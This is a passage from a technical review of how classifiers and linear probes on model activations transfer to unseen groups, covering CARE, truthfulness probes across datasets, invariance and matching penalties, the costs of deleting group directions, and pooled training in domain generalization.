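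Karlekar and colleagues tried three such penalties. The first is the variance of the groups' losses (V-REx), the second is the gap between the worst group's loss and the average (based on GroupDRO), and the third is the penalty from invariant risk minimization (IRM). On validation data with the same mix of groups as the training data, the worst-group penalty raised the shared direction's average accuracy from 84.5% to 89–90%. The variance penalty raised it to about 88%, while the IRM penalty lowered it to about 71%.

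Karlekar and colleagues also prove that CARE recovers the true shared direction in their simplified model if the first two losses are weighted in a particular ratio. In six of their ten experimental settings, validation set the second loss's weight to zero, so the proof doesn't cover the directions found in those settings.

After training, CARE can score a text with the shared direction alone, or add the residual if the text's group is known. For an unseen group, it can use only the shared direction.

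### Reversing the link between group and label

One task is to tell from the activations whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. The groups are simple subjects ("The boy") and subjects with a relative clause ("The grandfather that the father visits"). In training, 95% of the singular subjects were simple and 95% of the plural ones had a relative clause. The test sets kept this link, removed it or reversed it. The table gives accuracy for layer 10 of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

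| Method | Same link | No link | Reversed link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 93.3% | 50.0% | 6.0% |
| Logistic regression | 93.2% | 56.6% | 19.2% |
| CARE, shared direction | 99.4% | 90.9% | 84.5% |
| CARE, shared direction and residual | 99.7% | 92.0% | 85.9% |

A rule that ignored the subject's number and checked only for a relative clause would score about 95%, 50% and 5%. The difference of means had almost the same scores here and in the three other agreement settings, so it was measuring sentence type. Logistic regression was only slightly better. Its scores imply it got about 97% of the typical combinations right but only 15% of the unusual ones, such as a plural subject without a relative clause. CARE's shared direction got nearly all of the typical combinations right and about 84% of the unusual ones.

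Across three tasks and several models, one of CARE's two versions was significantly more accurate than every other method in 28 of 30 comparisons, but its absolute accuracy varied. In one task, harmful requests were usually disguised in training and harmless ones were usually direct. When this pattern was reversed, the shared direction was 81.5% accurate for Gemma-2B. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 44.5% accurate at one layer and 51.5% at another, no better than guessing, though logistic regression did even worse.

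Adding the residual sometimes lowered the score sharply. On the agreement task with Ministral-3B, another small model, the shared direction scored 79.4% under the reversed link, but the shared direction and residual together scored 6.1%, which is again the score of a rule that uses only sentence type. This probably happened because 95% of each group's training examples had the same label. A residual that raises or lowers all of a group's scores together is then right on 95% of those examples without measuring grammatical number.

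### Does CARE need the group labels?

Karlekar and colleagues tested how errors in the group labels affect CARE by flipping some of the labels before training on the agreement task. Flipping half of them made the labels pure noise. Yet under the reversed link, GPT-2's shared direction scored 88.0% with these labels, compared with 83.5% with correct ones. Ministral-3B's scored 75.0% with half the labels flipped and 77.6% with correct labels.

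This result is useful to anyone with unreliable group labels. But if CARE's shared direction works just as well with random groups, separating the real groups can't be the main reason it beats logistic regression in these two settings. Some other feature of the training must matter, perhaps the requirement that each direction has length one. A simple test would be to fit a single direction under the same constraint, without groups.

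### Target groups that CARE had never seen

The toxicity experiment comes closest to testing unseen groups. It used statements about eight target groups from Hartvigsen and colleagues' dataset: Asian, Black, Chinese, LGBTQ, Mexican and Middle Eastern people, women, and people with physical disabilities. In the training data, 65% of the statements were about LGBTQ people and 5% were about each of the other groups. With 356 statements in total, each of the smaller groups had about 18.

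Karlekar and colleagues then tested the directions on statements about five groups they had not used for training or validation: Jewish, Latino, Muslim and Native American people, and people with mental disabilities. The shared direction had the highest average accuracy in all three model settings (two layers of GPT-2 and one of Ministral-3B) and was the best method in 11 of the 15 combinations of setting and group.

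The shared direction was the best method, but its accuracy was still low. Even on an equal mix of the eight familiar groups, it scored only 61.5% and 70.2% for the two GPT-2 layers and 83.1% for Ministral-3B. Logistic regression scored 62.7%, 63.0% and 74.1%.

The 15 cases are also weaker evidence than 15 different groups would be, because they are the same five groups tested three times. The 95% intervals in the comparison come from 20 training runs, so they reflect chance in training but not how much the result would vary with other groups. Some of the new groups are also closely related to old ones, such as Latino and Mexican people, or mental and physical disabilities. The experiment is still good evidence that some directions transfer better than others, but it doesn't show whether leftover group offsets cause the remaining errors.

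Karlekar and colleagues also tested their directions for harmful requests on a dataset they had not used in training. They took 400 prompts from WildGuard, a safety benchmark that, like their training data, contains both direct and disguised prompts. For Gemma-2B, the shared direction was 79.7% accurate, compared with 66.5% for the best other method. Adding the residual lowered accuracy to 64.7%.

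A difference of 13 points on 400 prompts is unlikely to be due to chance. But the advantage was only 3.0 and 3.5 points for the two Qwen2.5-7B layers, which could partly depend on which prompts were in the sample. The training and test datasets also share several creators, so they may be more alike than unrelated datasets would be.

### The swap test

A residual can contain two very different things. It may be a spurious sign of the group that happened to predict the label in training, or it may be the way that this group really encodes the concept. Karlekar and colleagues' *swap test* is meant to distinguish them. It scores each example twice, once with its own group's residual and once with the other group's:

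swap cost = accuracy with own residual − accuracy with the other residual

Swapping the residuals between groups should make no difference if they contain nothing about the concept, but it should make most predictions wrong if the groups encode the concept in opposite ways. For example, suppose that toxic texts average +2 and harmless ones −2 along some direction in group A, that the signs are reversed in group B, and that the standard deviation is 1. A classifier that uses this direction with the right sign for each group is correct 98% of the time, which falls to 2% after a swap.

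Karlekar and colleagues checked the test on artificial data where they knew the answer. They added label signals that they designed to real GPT-2 activations, which served as noise, and reversed the link between group and label for testing. In the table, CARE uses the shared direction, the correct residual and the variance penalty.

| Where the label signal is | Logistic regression | CARE | Swap cost |
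|---|---|---|---|
| In a shared direction only, with a spurious group shift | 99.7% | 99.7% | Near zero |
| In a shared direction and perpendicular group directions | 100.0% | 100.0% | Modest |
| In a shared direction and group directions that partly oppose it | 95.8% | 99.7% | Large |
| In conflicting group directions only | 54.1% | 96.4% | Large |

The test gave the right answer in all four cases, but it could be harder to interpret on real activations. A swap would also change the accuracy if the residual only raised or lowered all of a group's scores, as Ministral-3B's seems to. Subtracting each group's class-balanced mean first would prevent this.

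Deleting the group directions does no harm in the first case, but in the last it would delete the concept itself and reduce accuracy on familiar groups from 96% to about chance. A probe that predicts the group can't be used to distinguish these cases, and nuisance attribute projection would delete the group directions in both.

Keeping the residuals wouldn't help with an unseen group either. If the groups share no direction, the only solution is to get labelled examples from the new group.

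### Truthfulness probes on new datasets

Many more studies have tested transfer for truthfulness, with datasets as the groups. Most of them measure the AUC within each test dataset. A leftover offset can't lower a linear probe's AUC within a dataset, so a drop must have another cause, such as the model encoding the label along a different direction in the new dataset.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained linear probes on seven question sets to predict whether a language model's own answer was correct. Probes transferred well among three sets of general-knowledge questions but poorly to biology and mathematics. In a two-dimensional plot, the activations clustered clearly by task, while correct and incorrect answers were much less separated. Azizian and colleagues suggest that these clusters explain the failures. The distance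 between clusters can't explain them by itself, because it is only an offset, but the direction that separates correct from incorrect answers could also differ between clusters.

They found that it did. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Azizian and colleagues call these pairs near-orthogonal, but that overstates how different they are. Two random directions in this 3,584-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so even a value of 0.3 would mean that the probes had a good deal in common.

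The ordinary cosine is a poor guide to transfer because it counts dimensions in which the activations hardly vary. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) instead weighted the dimensions by their covariance on the test data. Their measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is not very surprising, because the measure is essentially the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data. Computing it also requires a probe trained on the test dataset, so it can't be used to predict transfer to a new group.

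### Training on several datasets

If probes fail because each learns a direction specific to its dataset, training on several datasets should help. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that it can. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, had average AUCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. They then trained probes on three datasets at a time and tested them on the one left out. The average AUC rose from 0.39 to 0.81 for Mistral-7B and from 0.66 to 0.91 for Qwen2-7B, but barely changed for the smallest GPT-2, staying at 0.50.

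These averages leave out a fifth dataset, HaluEval, on which the TruthfulQA probes had AUCs of 0.18 to 0.47. A probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, and its direction was nearly perpendicular to the TruthfulQA one. Cho and colleagues conclude that the signal is present but lies in a different direction. The HaluEval probe could also have reached 0.99 by predicting the label from something other than truth, such as the style of the answers.

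Azizian and colleagues had less success with the same approach. Probes trained on six tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. The best weighted combination of the six probes' directions, found using labels from the seventh task, also did worse. Part of the new task's direction therefore lay outside the span of the old ones, which is the same problem that a projection has with a new group's offset.

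The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since training on several datasets can work better than training on one but worse than training on the target. The tests also differed. Cho and colleagues used correct and incorrect answers supplied by the datasets, while Azizian and colleagues used answers the model generated on tasks ranging from trivia to mathematics.

The choice of held-out dataset can matter more than the choice of method. In *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026), a standard probe trained on three datasets had a macro-F1 of 73.9 on held-out TriviaQA and 56.2 on held-out MMLU, a set of exam questions. A method that also uses the model's judgement of its own answer improved these scores by only 3 to 4 points.

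### Shared and specific directions can coexist

Ying and colleagues argue that a language model can have both a general truth direction and more specific ones, so asking whether it has one or many is badly posed. They trained linear probes on five types of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. Probes trained on one type generally worked well on the others. But they scored only about 0.55 at detecting sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to match what the user believes.

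A single probe trained on every type of data, including the sycophantic lies, worked well on all of them. This shows that a common direction exists, but not that it can be found without examples of sycophancy, so the result is not evidence of transfer to an unseen group.

Ying and colleagues also used the erasure methods INLP and LEACE to look for both kinds of direction. They first deleted directions that worked for every type of data, then directions shared by only some types. Probes trained on what was left were accurate on their own type and close to chance on the others. In a separate experiment, they deleted the truth signal of one type of statement. New probes for the other types were still perfectly accurate on their own data, but some no longer transferred to other types whose signal had not been erased.

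### When transfer works

Several studies found good transfer, mostly between similar datasets. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a nonlinear probe trained on school mathematics problems predicted when a model was likely to fail at olympiad problems almost as well as a probe trained on olympiad problems. Transfer in the other direction was slightly worse. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU itself, so clean training data can matter more than data that matches the test set.

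However, a probe can transfer poorly even when the new task resembles one it was trained on. The probes in *Grounding Probes* (2026), trained on the RAGTruth dataset, scored 0.84 to 0.94 on HaluEval's question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 on its summaries, even though RAGTruth also contains summaries.

Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to improve transfer by changing the labels. Correct answers may differ from wrong ones in length or phrasing, and a probe can learn these cues instead of correctness. The researchers added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was right. Each answer's length and style then occur equally often with either label, so they don't help the probe predict it.

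The probes were small neural networks trained only on TriviaQA. The table compares their AUC on two new datasets with that of ordinary probes, which predict correctness directly.

| Model | HaluEval, ordinary | HaluEval, balanced | PopQA, ordinary | PopQA, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

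The balanced probes did better in five of six cases, although the ordinary probes did better on TriviaQA itself for two of the three models. This is consistent with ordinary probes relying on cues specific to their training data. But the two kinds of probe also used activations from different tokens, so the labels may not fully explain the difference.

Bhandari and colleagues also found that neural networks usually transferred better than linear probes, and concluded that a single direction misses part of the signal. Their labels favour this result because each label depends on the combination of whether the answer is correct and which word follows it. A neural network can combine these two facts, whereas a linear probe succeeds only if the activations already contain a direction for whether the two agree.

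Their last experiment shows that deleting directions that seem unimportant can make a probe worse on new data. They kept only the 64 directions (out of 2,304) along which Gemma's TriviaQA activations were largest and trained a new probe on those. It retained 85% of the original probe's advantage over chance on TriviaQA and 95% on HaluEval, but only 56% on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. Some of the directions that mattered most on PopQA had made little difference on TriviaQA.

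## Does removing more group information help on a new group?

Removing group information could help because a classifier can't use a hospital's stain as a shortcut if nothing in the representation distinguishes the training hospitals. It then has to rely on something else, which is more likely to work at a new hospital. Erasing personal signatures from brain recordings improved accuracy on several tasks, which gives this argument some support, although the eraser was probably fitted partly on the test subjects' data.

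But the argument covers only the training groups. Deleting more group information from their data does not reveal the directions in which only a new hospital differs, and each further deletion may also remove information the classifier needs.

### From no removal to almost complete removal

*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* tested this on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, where each style is a group. The model combines several small networks, called experts, and a router sets how much each one contributes for a given image. Training on three styles included a penalty on differences between styles within each class. The table shows the results as the weight on this penalty increased.

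| Penalty weight | Remaining difference between styles | Accuracy of a probe for style | Accuracy on the unseen style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0548 | 93.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.001 | 0.0262 | 92.5% | 89.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.0251 | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.0219 | 80.1% | 89.2% |
| 1 | 0.0211 | 75.5% | 84.1% |
| 10 | 0.0011 | 34.6% | 16.1% |

Guessing at random would identify the training style 33% of the time and the object about 14% of the time. The best model gained 2.4 points on the unseen style, yet a probe could still identify the training style 89.5% of the time. Removing more style information, until the probe's accuracy fell to 80.1%, eliminated the gain, and removing enough to reduce the probe to chance ruined the object classifier.

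The last row probably reflects a degenerate solution. A network that maps every image to the same vector satisfies the penalty perfectly but can't recognise anything. The sweep doesn't include accuracy on the training styles, so we can't tell whether the strongest penalty hurt accuracy more on the new style than on those. It also used a single split of PACS, so it is weak evidence for any particular best weight.

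Averaged over all four choices of unseen style, the same architecture scored 89.1% with no penalty, 87.1% with a penalty on every pair of styles, and 90.9% when the router selected which pairs to align for each class. Which pairs are aligned therefore seems to matter. However, the version with the router's selection scored only 89.0% without two extra terms that make each image use few experts and spread the images evenly among the experts.

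### Why matching can force errors

Matching can do harm even when the representation doesn't collapse. Suppose 80 of 100 patches from hospital A contain tumour, compared with 20 of 100 from hospital B, and a method gives both hospitals exactly the same distribution of representations. Any classifier using those representations then flags the same share of patches at both. If it flags 50 out of 100, it misses at least 30 tumours at A and raises at least 30 false alarms at B. Flagging more or fewer can't bring the sum of the two hospitals' error rates below 60%, even if a perfect classifier existed before matching.

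Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a general lower bound of this kind for two-class problems:

ε_A + ε_B ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²

Here ε_A and ε_B are the error rates in the two groups, d_Y is the distance between their label distributions, and d_Z is the distance between their distributions of representations. Both distances are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The bound applies when d_Y is at least as large as d_Z. In the example, d_Y is about 0.53 and perfect matching makes d_Z zero, so the two error rates must add up to at least 14%. The direct count gives a much higher minimum, but the bound also covers partial matching.

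The same arithmetic applies to a new hospital. If half the patches from the training hospitals contain tumour, a good classifier flags about half of them. If only 10% of a new hospital's patches contain tumour, but its representations match theirs perfectly, the classifier still flags half and gets at least 40% of the patches wrong. The representations from a hospital with fewer tumours should therefore differ from the others. This bound doesn't cover methods that match only the means, such as LEACE, but He and colleagues proved that matching the means leads to a similar conflict.

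Equal label rates don't guarantee safety either. Zhao and colleagues give an example with one feature, x:

- In the old group, x is spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is positive above −½.
- In the new group, x is spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is positive below 1½.

Half of each group is positive, and the rule "positive between −½ and 1½" is right every time. Adding 1 to every value in the old group and subtracting 1 from every value in the new one leaves both groups spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the positives are in the upper half for the old group and the lower half for the new one. Any value a classifier gets right in one group, it gets wrong in the other, so the two error rates always add up to 100%.

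Subtracting each group's offset would produce exactly these shifts. A simple cut-off learned on the old group would be wrong on half of the new group before the shift and on all of it afterwards. Recentring is safe only when the groups encode the label in the same direction.

Zhao and colleagues also trained domain-adversarial networks (DANN) to transfer between three collections of digit images, using unlabelled images from the target collection. In four transfers, target accuracy peaked within about ten iterations and then slowly declined, while training accuracy kept improving. The proportions of each digit differ between collections, so the decline is consistent with the bound, but long adversarial training could also have lowered accuracy in other ways.

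*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proposes matching the groups within each class instead. This avoids the conflict over label rates and would also have exposed the problem in the one-feature example. But a new group comes without labels, so any such method has to estimate the classes of that group's examples. Matching within classes can also still remove too much information, as the PACS penalty did.

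### What deletion costs

Deleting a feature changes how a model uses the others. Khani and Liang (2020) show this in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, using linear models that have more features than training examples. Many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly, and Khani and Liang assume that training picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

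In their simplest example, the target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Without s, the model gives z₁ a weight of 2 and z₂ a weight of 0. With s, it gives z₁ and s a weight of 1 each, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². Its prediction is then z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂.

If α is 2, the model that uses s is exactly right, and deleting s makes it ignore z₂. If α is −2, the model that uses s does worse on z₂ than one that ignores z₂, so deletion helps. Both values of α fit the training data equally well because z₂ never varied there. Deletion may therefore help or hurt on a new group that varies along z₂, and no test on the training groups would show which.

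Khani and Liang prove that removing a spurious feature s can lower accuracy even when the data are balanced so that s is independent of the target y. In their experiments on images and online comments, removing spurious features lowered average accuracy, though some groups gained and others lost. When the task was to detect lipstick in celebrity photographs, removing hair colour made the model more sensitive to earrings. They could avoid most of the loss by using the full model, which kept the spurious features, to label extra data and then training the reduced model on those labels. This requires suitable unlabelled data, but the data need not come from the new group.

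Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, measured how much deleting a group direction harms models that forecast students' progress. They used three educational datasets and divided students into two groups in five ways: by school performance, eligibility for financial support, area deprivation, disability and gender. For each division, they split the data into training and test sets five times, giving 25 splits in all.

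In each of the 25 splits, they deleted four directions chosen to capture the difference between the groups and how the model carries that difference forward in time. In 21 splits, this caused a larger error than any of 50 random deletions of four directions.

Random directions are a lenient comparison, because the method is designed to pick directions that the forecasts use heavily. Repeating the method with shuffled group labels is a fairer control. On ASSISTments, a set of online tutoring records, the error in forecasting knowledge one step ahead was 0.007 without deletion, 0.037 with labels shuffled between students, 0.045 with labels shuffled between schools and 0.058 with the real labels. Much of the increase in error therefore came from how the method chooses directions. But LEACE, which deleted only one direction, also raised the error to 0.055.

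These ratios are so large partly because measured knowledge changes slowly, so the original model's error in forecasting the next step was close to zero. For forecasts 10 to 20 steps ahead, deletion raised the error by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.8.

Hounzinhin and colleagues also derive the minimum price of making the average prediction equal in both groups. For any predictor that sees the representation but not the group label, the extra mean squared error is at least

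p₀p₁Δ² / R²

where p₀ and p₁ are the two groups' shares of the data, Δ is the gap between their average predictions under the best predictor, and R² is the share of the variance in group membership that the representation explains. This equals the variance of the best predictions times their squared correlation with the estimated probability of belonging to the group. For gender, that correlation was about 0.27 in size, so the price was 7% of the variance. For disability it was 0.77, and the price was 59%.

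Deleting group information from a representation can remove much of the information that predicts the outcome, even when the representation reveals little about the group. In these datasets, a linear model explained at most 6% of the variance in group membership. In a simulation where the group difference lay along the direction that predicts the outcome, deletion removed nearly all of the predictive variance, even when the representation explained only 1% of group membership. Deletion removed no predictive variance when the difference lay along a direction that didn't predict the outcome.

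These losses were measured on new students, but both of their groups were in the training data and the gap between the groups was real. Deletion could still help on a new group where the link between group and outcome is different. The school groups are also unusual because Hounzinhin and colleagues defined them by the schools' later results, so group membership almost inevitably overlaps with students' knowledge.

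### Pooling the groups instead

The simplest alternative is to pool the training groups and train without a penalty on group structure. Pooling already discourages shortcuts whose link to the label reverses between training groups, as in the earlier example with three features.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared pooled training with eight other methods on seven image collections. In their test suite, DomainBed, every method used the same network, the same data and 20 random choices of settings for each held-out group. They repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks, and found that carefully tuned pooled training was as good as the best published methods. On PACS, pooled training scored 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier result they cite. They used a larger network than most earlier work and randomly altered the training images, so earlier methods had probably looked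 better partly because their baselines were weak.

The methods score close together in the DomainBed results that *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reproduces. Over six collections, pooled training averaged 70.9%, invariant risk minimization (IRM) 70.6%, and CORAL, which matches the groups' means and covariances, 71.8%. On PACS, *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* reports 85.5% for pooled training, 83.7% for DANN and 82.6% for a version of DANN that matches groups within each class. CORAL's small lead did not hold in the mixture-of-experts study's comparison on four collections, where it scored 1.7 points below pooled training.

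Later comparisons mostly agree with DomainBed, which dates from 2020. *ERM++* (2023) tuned pooled training further and beat all the recent specialised methods on the DomainBed collections. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compared training objectives in two settings and found no alternative significantly better overall than pooled training in either. Several alternatives were significantly worse in one setting.

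Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive recent test in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, training 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They conclude that specialised methods are only marginally better than pooled training and that none is consistently the best. In sentiment analysis, the best method scored 66.6% and pooled training 65.6%.

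Their detailed results are somewhat more favorable to invariance than this summary suggests. One method, JAT, uses gradient reversal to hide the group, as DANN does. With several training groups, JAT had higher average accuracy than pooled training in all ten comparisons, by 0.5 to 4.1 points. However, eight of the ten use the same two collections with different combinations of inputs, so they are far from independent.

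The largest gain was in diagnosing motor faults under new operating conditions, where MOOSA raised accuracy from 69.9% to 78.2%. MOOSA trains the network on additional tasks, such as predicting one type of signal from another, so its gain is not evidence that removing group information helps. A model trained on the held-out condition's own data scored 99.9%, so the recordings were not inherently difficult. No method closed even half of the gap between 69.9% and 99.9%.

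*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) proves that pooling is suboptimal when the correct label for the same input depends on the group, as it would if two hospitals graded borderline tissue by different rules. The remedy in that case is to give the model *more* information about the group, which helps with a new hospital only if we know something relevant about it.

### More groups and larger pretraining

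More varied training groups can help even without more data. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* tested this on coloured images of digits, where colour was a misleading cue in training and carried no information about the label in the held-out group. The paper increased the number of training groups from 3 to 17 while keeping the total amount of training data fixed. The table shows accuracy on the held-out group for CORAL with a weak and a very strong penalty.

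| Training groups | Penalty weight 1 | Penalty weight 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| 7 | 68.5% | 60.0% |
| 9 | 72.0% | 64.9% |
| 11 | 70.4% | 67.7% |
| 17 | 69.4% | 59.8% |

With three groups, both versions performed at chance. Going from three groups to nine raised accuracy by 21 points with the weak penalty, far more than changing the penalty did at any number of groups. Accuracy later declined as the number of groups grew, and it fell more under the strong penalty. The study's explanation is that each added group imposes new constraints, which leaves fewer usable features for a method that requires exact matching. Each group also supplied less data as more were added, which may account for some of the decline.

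Losing features in this way protected the new group in the three-feature example, but it is harmful when matching removes features that would have worked in a new group.

Larger pretraining makes a bigger difference on the standard image collections. In *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*, Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on frozen representations from vision transformers with the same architecture but different pretraining. Average accuracy on held-out groups over five collections was 67.3% with pretraining on ImageNet, a labelled image collection, and 75.7% with CLIP's pretraining on 400 million captioned images. Neither classifier was designed to remove group information, and Lyou and colleagues found plenty of it in both representations.

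This is consistent with Galstyan and colleagues' finding that invariance is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance on unseen groups. But some of CLIP's advantage may come from having seen similar styles in pretraining, and more pretraining doesn't always help. On photographs of wild animals from unseen camera locations, CLIP scored only 34.4% without further training, while a linear classifier on its representations reached 57.3%.

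### The strongest results for invariance

Lyou and colleagues provide the best recent evidence that enforcing invariance can work. Their method represents each class by a fixed point, the vector that a text model computes for a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". Training moves each image's representation towards the point for its class and away from the others. Two further loss terms align the average of each class with its point and cluster each class's images tightly. Photographs and sketches of dogs therefore end up close together, although the method never uses group labels.

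| Pretrained network | Best earlier method | Text-anchored method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 68.3% | 75.4% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 75.5% | 79.5% |
| Vision transformer, CLIP | 79.2% | 86.3% |

These are averages over the same five collections, and the gains are large for this field. The terms that tighten the classes seem to account for much of the improvement. On DomainNet, which has 345 classes in six styles, ResNet-50 scored 35.5% without either term, 57.6% with the clustering term and 58.3% with both.

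On one collection, a model trained only on text supplied points as good as those from CLIP's text model (79.1% against 79.0%), which suggests that the result there didn't depend on CLIP knowing the test styles. Random points gave 76.6% on the same collection. They worked much worse on DomainNet, at 36.4%, so the meaning of the text matters when there are many classes. Lyou and colleagues also found a clear gain with DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels, which they consider less likely to have an unfair advantage from its pretraining.

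It's less clear that the gains come from removing *group* information. The clustering term reduces all variation within a class, including pose, background and lighting. Lyou and colleagues show that images of houses from different styles merge into one cluster, and that the representation retains less information about the input once the class is known. Neither result distinguishes the loss of group structure from the loss of other variation. A useful control would reduce the variation within each style equally but leave the distances between styles unchanged.

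The mixture-of-experts study found a second positive result, on camera-trap photographs from many locations. Compared with the better of two other mixture models, selective alignment raised macro-F1 at unseen locations from 28.0 to 33.2. It also raised the score at familiar locations from 47.3 to 51.1, so a good part of the benefit was not specific to new groups.

### Keeping the group but not using it

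A model can also keep group information in directions that its classifier doesn't use. Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Generalization via Compositional Feature Alignment*, train a network to do this in two stages:

1. Freeze the pretrained network and train two linear classifiers on its representations, one for the class and one for the group. Require every weight vector of one to be perpendicular to every weight vector of the other.
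2. Freeze both classifiers and train the network so that both predict well.

One paper proves that under ideal training, each training example's representation becomes the sum of a class part and a group part, which lie in perpendicular subspaces. The proof treats every representation as a vector that training can place anywhere, and it assumes that the classifiers' scores are scaled up enough. A probe could then easily identify the group, but the class scores would not depend on the group. This is better than deleting the group information if that information is useful for something else.

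*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* proves that, under standard training, a model can generalise to new combinations of familiar concepts only if its representations are sums of perpendicular parts, one for each concept. CLIP and two other families of vision models partly have this structure, and the models with more of it did better on unseen combinations. That correlation doesn't show that imposing the structure would improve generalisation.

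Wang and colleagues' experiments do impose it, and their method beat other ways of fine-tuning CLIP and DINOv2 on four image collections. But the tests used new combinations of classes and groups that had each appeared in training, such as sketches of an object that training had shown only in photographs. With a new style, the offset may lie outside the subspace reserved for groups, so it can still affect the class scores, just as it can survive a projection.
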